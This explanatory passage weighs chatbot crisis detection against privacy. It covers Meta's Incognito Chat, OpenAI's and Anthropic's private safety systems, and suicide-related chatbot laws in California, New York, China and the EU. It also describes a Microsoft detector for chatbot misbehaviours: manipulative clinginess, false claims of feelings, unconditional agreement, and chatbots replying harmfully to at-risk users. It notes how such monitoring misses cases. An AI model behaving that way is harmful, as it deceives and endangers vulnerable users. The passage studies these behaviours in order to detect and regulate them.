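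The user's phone encrypts the message so that only the isolated hardware can open it. The phone then sends it through another company's relay, which helps hide the user's internet address from Meta. The hardware decrypts the message, runs the model, encrypts the reply and then clears its memory. The session ends when the user closes the app or locks the phone.

If the woman wrote Tuesday's message in Incognito Chat, the model could still reply with sympathy and give her a helpline. A classifier running on the same hardware could also tell her phone to show a banner. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) doesn't mention either. The BBC's *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot* reports that Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the chatbot would err on the side of caution by refusing requests that could be interpreted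 as harmful.

Meta would know that she had used Incognito Chat but not what she said, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Meta's staff therefore couldn't review the conversation, tell anyone about it or call emergency services. By Wednesday, the chatbot would also have no record of Tuesday's conversation.

If she died, her family would probably never learn what the chatbot had told her, because neither they nor Meta could recover the conversations, as Sophie Rottenberg's family and the Raines had been able to do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, told the BBC that people's questions to an AI should remain private, but that this put a lot of trust in the AI not to lead them astray.

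*Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that the design makes safety work that relies on human review harder, but argues that Meta still made the right choice. That choice is easier to accept for an optional mode than for a whole product. But the mode will appeal most to people who want to keep a secret, and some of them will be in Rottenberg's position. Others may use it to ask for help when they would otherwise have asked nobody. There seems to be no evidence yet on which group is larger.

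Users also have to trust that the hardware works as Meta describes. *The Day the Provider* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the underlying system and that Meta fixed the eight serious ones before release. Another firm, NCC Group, examined the source code for a message-summary service built on the same technology and confirmed that it didn't retain data. Public logs should let outsiders check that Meta is running the software it says it is, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May the security firm Secorizon found the logs didn't seem to be fully working. This didn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats. TechRepublic also notes that the launch announcement gives no training policy for the chats, though Meta probably couldn't train a model on conversations it can't read or store.

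### OpenAI's plans for encryption

In August 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was "very serious" about encrypting temporary chats but had no timeline. Ordinary encrypted messaging lets only the sender and recipient read a message, but Axios pointed out that with a chatbot, the company is often one of those two parties.

In November 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI couldn't access them. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says that fully automated systems would look for safety problems and that a small team of reviewers might still see the most serious cases, including threats to someone's life.

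The two promises can't both hold for the same conversation. For reviewers to read what the woman wrote on Tuesday, the system has to unlock it for them when a classifier flags it. Encryption would then protect a conversation only until the classifier flagged it. Most of the unlocked conversations would probably still belong to people who weren't at risk. This arrangement would still be far more private than letting the company read everything, but OpenAI would have to explain that its promise that "even OpenAI" can't read conversations has an exception.

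A year later, OpenAI had built several parts of such a system for businesses. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which automatically checks for signs of misuse across related conversations. The customer either stores the conversations or holds the only keys to them. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the text. In November, the company also began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). This service runs OpenAI's models in isolated hardware.

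Anthropic announced a similar system for businesses in September, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account, and alerts go straight to the customer without anyone at Anthropic reading them.

Both companies built these systems to detect misuse rather than distress, and the systems suit businesses because somebody other than the user can act on an alert. If a hospital's chatbot flagged a patient's message, the hospital could read the conversation and phone the patient. But when the woman uses a chatbot at home, she is the customer, so the alert would go to her, which amounts to showing her a crisis banner.

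OpenAI makes one exception to its rule against staff access, keeping images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them. A company could make a similar exception for suicide risk, though it would apply to far more conversations and depend on much less certain judgments.

If a closed system wrongly flags someone, they may also find it hard to object. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that this technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals among the remaining challenges. Customers who want OpenAI to reconsider a decision can choose to share the relevant text, but they then lose some of the privacy they wanted.

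None of this covers ordinary ChatGPT users yet. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* confirms that the arrangement excludes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI seems able to read conversations in every consumer version of ChatGPT.

### Notes that expire

In Wednesday's chat, one of OpenAI's safety summaries could give ChatGPT a short note about Tuesday. ChatGPT could then answer the question about the dog and ask the woman how she has been since the night before.

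A note limits what the model uses, but not necessarily what the company stores. If Tuesday's conversation stays in the woman's history, the note adds to the stored data. It reduces that data only if the company deletes the conversation. A reviewer would then have only one sentence, written by a model that sometimes gets facts wrong, which is a poor basis for contacting her sister.

The limits on a note's purpose and lifetime are also company policy. A court could order OpenAI to preserve the notes, as one did with deleted chats. It would be safer to store the note encrypted on the woman's phone and send it to isolated hardware when she opens a new chat. That would give a sealed chatbot some memory of a crisis without the company keeping a record, though the note would be lost if she switched devices.

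### Checking the chatbot's replies

A company can also learn about risk by examining the chatbot's replies instead of diagnosing the user. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a method Microsoft researchers developed to do this. They argue that a transcript can't establish whether a conversation has harmed someone, because the same affectionate reply might be harmless to one person and deepen another's dependence. Software can more easily detect risky behaviour by the chatbot, and the company controls the chatbot's side of the conversation.

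The researchers chose eight behaviours. Four are claims by the chatbot that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising to agree with the user no matter what, and helping the user invade someone else's privacy.

To build a detector, researchers collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots, mostly to prompts that might provoke one of these behaviours. A language model labelled each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority label was kept. One person then checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

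The best detector works in two steps. First, software converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model uses them to score each behaviour. The researchers set the thresholds to catch at least 90% of real instances in a development set, which let through many false alarms. Second, a large language model judges only the behaviours that scored above the threshold, again by majority vote over three attempts. The system flags a behaviour only if it passes both steps.

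On human-labelled replies that the detector had never seen, 86% of its flags were right and it found 76% of the real instances, averaged across the eight behaviours. When the language model judged every reply without the first step, 80% of its flags were right and it found 78% of the real instances. The first step therefore removed some false alarms while missing slightly more real instances, and it cut the number of calls to the language model by 73%.

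The saving was larger in everyday conversations, where these behaviours are rare. Akpinar and colleagues tried the detector on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. Checking every reply for all eight behaviours would have taken about 80,500 judgments. The first step cut this by 97.1%, to about 2,300. A company with hundreds of millions of users could probably afford to monitor replies this way, but not to have a large model judge each one.

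The WildChat test measures cost but not accuracy, because nobody had labelled the replies. The two-step detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, which is puzzling because the detector is supposed to flag a reply only when the judge agrees. The judge can give different answers on different runs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap doesn't affect the 97.1% figure, which depends only on the first step.

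Accuracy also varied with the type of conversation. In a small set of replies from people's chatbot conversations that showed signs of delusion, about 97% of the detector's flags were right. In excerpts from the companion app Replika, the figure was about 76%, with wide margins of error. Replika's characters often narrate physical actions in role play, and the researchers had left role play out of the training data.

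The detector's flags tended to cluster. In 705 longer conversations from the research on delusions, a behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in a reply if the detector had found it in the previous one. A single flag means little, but a run of them could show a company that a conversation is going wrong or that an update has made its chatbot clingier.

This method would help the woman only if the chatbot showed one of the eight bad behaviours. If it answered Tuesday's message by begging her not to leave because it would be lonely, the detector would probably flag the reply. It wouldn't flag a cheerful list of rescue charities on Wednesday, because it doesn't look for distress and none of the eight behaviours concerns suicide. Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using the detector's results to judge particular users, so those results shouldn't trigger a banner or an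 alert.

A company could also check the chatbot's replies for behaviours that concern suicide, such as agreeing with a user that life is hopeless. This would be useful because Liao and colleagues found that some chatbots recognised a user's risk and still replied harmfully. But whether a chatbot should have offered a helpline depends on what the user wrote, so checking for a missing helpline would require reading the user's messages too.

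A chatbot's replies can also reveal a lot about the user. For example, "I'm sorry you've felt this way since your divorce" repeats two private facts. The researchers recommend encrypting the results, restricting access to them and deleting them once they are no longer needed for monitoring. They also suggest testing the detector on synthetic and public conversations, so that staff don't routinely have to read users' chats.

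### Counting cases without identifying anyone

A company needs only totals to learn whether crisis flags rose after an update, or how often people who see a banner tap on a helpline. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, uses a language model to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar ones together. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This limits what analysts learn, but the company still has the conversations, and a court could demand them.

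A company can also estimate how many users are flagged without receiving a reliable record of whether any particular user was. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea, called randomised response, in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing subjects. Suppose a classifier runs on each user's phone, and once a week the phone flips a virtual coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether the classifier flagged its owner. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whether or not the owner was flagged.

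About a quarter of the phones will report "yes" by chance. If the classifier flagged 0.15% of users, a "yes" from the woman's phone would raise the probability that she was one of them only to about 0.45%. But the company knows how often the coins produce a "yes" by chance, so it can correct the total. If a share *y* of all phones report "yes", the estimated share of flagged users is 2*y* − 0.5. For example, if 25.075% of phones report "yes", the estimate is 0.15%.

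This method works only for very large groups. With one million users, the margin of error would be about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the rate being measured. With 100 million, it would shrink to about 0.017 points, small enough for a company to detect a 25% rise in flags. A company could use this method to monitor ChatGPT's users as a whole, but not users in a small country or speakers of a language in which the classifier might be failing.

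## What the law requires

California, New York and China require the makers of some chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so these companies have to detect such thoughts. European data protection law and a few American states' health-data laws restrict what a company may infer about someone's mental health and whom it may tell. A company with users in several places may have to satisfy both kinds of law.

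### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition depends on a system's capabilities rather than how its maker advertises it, so ChatGPT and Claude probably count. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can't discuss mental health or anything else outside the game, and simple voice-activated speakers.

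An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with anyone, adult or child, without maintaining a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The law doesn't define this content. Read literally, the phrase could include a sympathetic conversation about suicide, though legislators presumably meant harmful replies. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

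SB 243 sets no accuracy standard for crisis detection and doesn't require anyone to read the conversation, store it or alert another person. A company could therefore score a message, show a banner and immediately discard the score, as long as it added one to a running total.

Starting July 1, 2027, California law requires chatbot operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026, so companies should already be counting. Operators must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports may not contain identifiers or any other personal information about users, and the office will post data from them online.

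Companies' referral totals will be hard to compare. Claude's banner can reappear after about two hours, while Gemini's stays up, so the same evening might count as two referrals at one company and one at the other. A high total could also mean either that many users were in crisis or that the threshold for a referral was low. *SB 243*, a California Legislature analysis, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required independent audits and reports on how often companies detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The enacted law contains none of these requirements.

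Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", another term the law leaves undefined. Clinicians have structured interviews for this, but a classifier that scores a few lines of text isn't one, so a court may have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a company doesn't necessarily violate the law when its classifier misses a message from someone in distress. If the company maintained and published a reasonable protocol, the person's family might have a stronger claim under older laws on negligence or defective products, like those behind the Raine lawsuit. SB 243 still allows such claims.

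### California's new rules for children

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law, which isn't in force yet. It also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the crisis protocol (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026), so some of the wording above may change.

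*SB 1119* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill as it stood in June, so some details may have changed before it passed. That version gave companies until July 1, 2027 to comply. If a child's account was linked to a parent's and showed a substantial risk of serious harm, the operator had to notify the parent within 12 hours. It also had to tell the child in advance that this could happen. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT, the slowest alert took 72 hours.

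The June version also required operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours, unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot keep them. A company could still send an alert within 12 hours of a plain statement of suicidal intent, but it couldn't connect hints spread over several weeks. Legislators in effect gave up some ability to detect distress in exchange for privacy, and let parents reverse that choice.

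### New York and other states

New York's law is older than California's and more explicit about detection. It took effect on November 5, 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm. If the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988.

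*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) defines self-harm to include injury without intent to die. It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day and go into a suicide prevention fund.

New York's law covers fewer products than California's. To count as an AI companion, a system must remember earlier interactions to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions unprompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt. A chatbot with no memory may also fall outside the definition. Meta's Incognito Chat clears its memory after each session, so New York may not require it to show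 a helpline notice, even though no one at Meta could notice a user's distress.

A second New York law, signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law prohibits a dozen kinds of companion chatbot behaviour with under-18s, and that a court could order a company to shut down its chatbot or destroy data. The prohibited behaviours include encouraging self-harm, and penalties can reach $25,000, according to *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026).

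LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to check ages by several methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID, and then delete the age data. If the law covers ChatGPT, OpenAI may no longer be able to keep New York users' dates of birth after verifying their age.

Washington and Oregon also passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that require crisis protocols, and both take effect in January 2027. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy notes, but his warning doesn't suspend state laws.

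### HIPAA and state health-data laws

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) mainly binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually none of these, so HIPAA usually doesn't cover what people tell the chatbot about their health, though Americans often assume that federal law does. For example, HIPAA normally protects what a patient types into a chatbot provided by a hospital, but not the same sentence typed into ChatGPT at home.

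HIPAA allows a provider to disclose information without the patient's consent to someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat to health or safety, so extending it to every chatbot wouldn't prevent crisis alerts. It would give chatbot users other protections they now lack, such as limits on using health information for marketing.

The Federal Trade Commission punishes companies that break their own privacy promises. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers after promising users that the data would stay private. This approach works best when a company has made a clear promise, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

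Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers information about mental health even when an algorithm has inferred it from something else, such as a request to rehome a dog. A company needs the user's consent to collect such data, unless it needs the data to provide a service the user has asked for. Sharing the data generally requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. Users can sue under the act, though not under a similar law in Nevada.

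Washington's health-data law has exceptions for dealing with fraud, harassment and illegal activity, but none is clearly written for a user who may be suicidal. A crisis banner is probably defensible as part of a service the user requested, but an alert to a relative the user never named is much harder to defend. From January, the state's chatbot law will require companies to detect the same suicidal thoughts that the health-data law discourages them from inferring. A company can comply with both by showing a helpline and keeping nothing, but the more it stores or shares, the more it will need consent.

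California treats apps that market themselves as mental health services much like healthcare providers. A general chatbot can avoid this by not advertising itself as a therapist. New York has no equivalent to Washington's health-data privacy act, and its governor vetoed a health-data privacy bill in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). New York requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts but gives users little control over the resulting data.

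### China's rules on human-like AI

China imposes the strictest duty to act. Its final rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and appear in Japanese translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They apply to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and communication style.

Under Article 13, if a provider finds that a user is having extreme emotional swings, the chatbot must promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If suicide, self-harm or another situation clearly threatens the user's life or health, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This applies to adults as well as children, and the article contains no exception for users who object.

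The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have required providers to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and degree of dependence. It would also have required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final version drops the human takeover and the general duty to assess emotions. But to comply, providers still have to notice emotional swings and signs of excessive dependence, so they need much of the same monitoring.

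The draft required a guardian or emergency contact at registration only for minors and elderly people, but Article 12 of the final rules tells providers to ask users in general for these details. Unlike ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, this isn't left to the user. The rules don't mention whether the contact must agree to the role, or what a provider should do if the user is afraid of the contact.

The rules also require providers to encrypt conversations, let users delete them, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information. Providers may not share conversations with third parties without explicit consent or a legal basis. Article 13 presumably provides the legal basis for contacting a relative, but it doesn't specify how much of the conversation the provider may share.

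China's rules have two large gaps. Question-and-answer services and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, although people confide in those too. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to stop.

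In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding a person's mental state. This would protect a depressed 30-year-old better than a rule based on age, but the provider would first have to find out who was depressed.

### European data protection

No EU law specifically requires chatbots to look for suicidal users, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with information about those users. It defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status, and Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies.

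The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the rules on sensitive data broadly. In 2022, it held that data can be sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive information from it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it added that the prohibition on processing such data applies even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024, it treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customers might have been buying for somebody else.

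A flag marking a user as possibly suicidal is almost certainly health data, even when it is a false alarm. A label recording only that a conversation mentions suicide is less clearly health data, since it could apply to a novelist as well as a person in danger. But a company that treats the label as evidence of danger would struggle to argue that it reveals nothing about the user's health.

The company needs an ordinary legal basis for processing the data as well as one of Article 9's exceptions. Four exceptions seem relevant:

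- **Explicit consent** is the most straightforward. It has to be specific and freely given, so accepting a long set of general terms isn't enough, and users can withdraw it at any time.
- **Vital interests** covers emergencies, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An adult who is still typing usually can consent.
- **Health care** requires a professional bound by secrecy. A therapy app staffed by clinicians might qualify, but a chatbot company's ordinary reviewers probably wouldn't.
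- **Substantial public interest** requires a basis in EU or national law, and there seems to be no EU-wide law that provides one for crisis detection in chatbots.

Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, shows how legislators could supply such a basis. Its Data Protection Act allows organisations to process sensitive data without consent to safeguard children and certain adults at risk, if asking for consent would be unreasonable or would undermine the protection. The provision wouldn't cover every suicidal adult, only those who need care and support and can't protect themselves as a result.

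The GDPR gives users rights over what a company has inferred about them. A European user could ask OpenAI for a copy of any safety summary about them and have mistakes in it corrected. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, particularly decisions based on health data. An automatic call to the police might well be such a decision, so removing human reviewers to protect privacy could create another legal problem.

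The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for detecting distress in written chats. Its rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude written text. A system that detected distress in a user's voice could fall under these rules.

European regulators have acted against chatbot makers, but not over crisis detection. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined the company €5 million for failings that included having no proper legal basis for processing data and no age checks. The authority also temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over similar issues. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In these cases,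 a privacy regulator was asking companies to learn more about their users' ages. There seems to be no public decision on whether a chatbot may scan for suicidal thoughts, so companies have to work from general principles or exclude the EU, as Facebook did with its earlier system.

### The same message in three places

Suppose an adult tells a companion chatbot, "I've decided this weekend will be my last," and the classifier correctly flags the message. The table compares the provider's legal position in California, the EU and China, assuming the chatbot falls under the local rules and the user has agreed only to the ordinary terms.

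| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | Refer the user to a crisis service and count the referral | Have an exception under Article 9 for the flag, and explain how it uses the data | Intervene, offer help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| May | Have staff review the message; contact emergency services if death or serious injury seems imminent | Show helplines to every user; act without consent if the user becomes incapable of giving it | Keep the logs that the law requires |
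| May not | Identify the user in its annual report, or break its own privacy promises | Store or share the flag without a valid exception | Train on sensitive parts of the chat without separate consent, or share it with others without consent or a legal basis |

The law is least clear on what a European provider may do. Strictly applied, the GDPR could require explicit consent even for a classifier that triggers a helpline banner and immediately discards its score, because the scoring itself processes health data. A regulator seems unlikely to penalize a company for offering someone a helpline, but there is no ruling on this. A company could avoid the question by showing helplines to everyone, or by asking users to consent to crisis detection when they sign up.

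Once an employee has read the message, other laws may matter too. Germany and France, for example, make it a crime not to help a person in danger when one could do so safely. Lawyers could argue about how these laws apply to a contractor in another country reading a stranger's chat, but they give a European company a reason to decide beforehand what its reviewers should do.

In California, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose conversations to the police. A federal law on stored communications allows the providers it covers to give a conversation to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. Courts haven't settled how far the law applies to chatbots.

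In California, the EU and China, it is fairly easy to help a user who has named a contact and explicitly agreed to alerts. The laws differ most over someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who asked ChatGPT to keep everything private. In California, the company could respect her request or, in an emergency, override it. In the EU, it probably couldn't alert her family while she was able to refuse. In China, the provider of a companion app would have to alert them.
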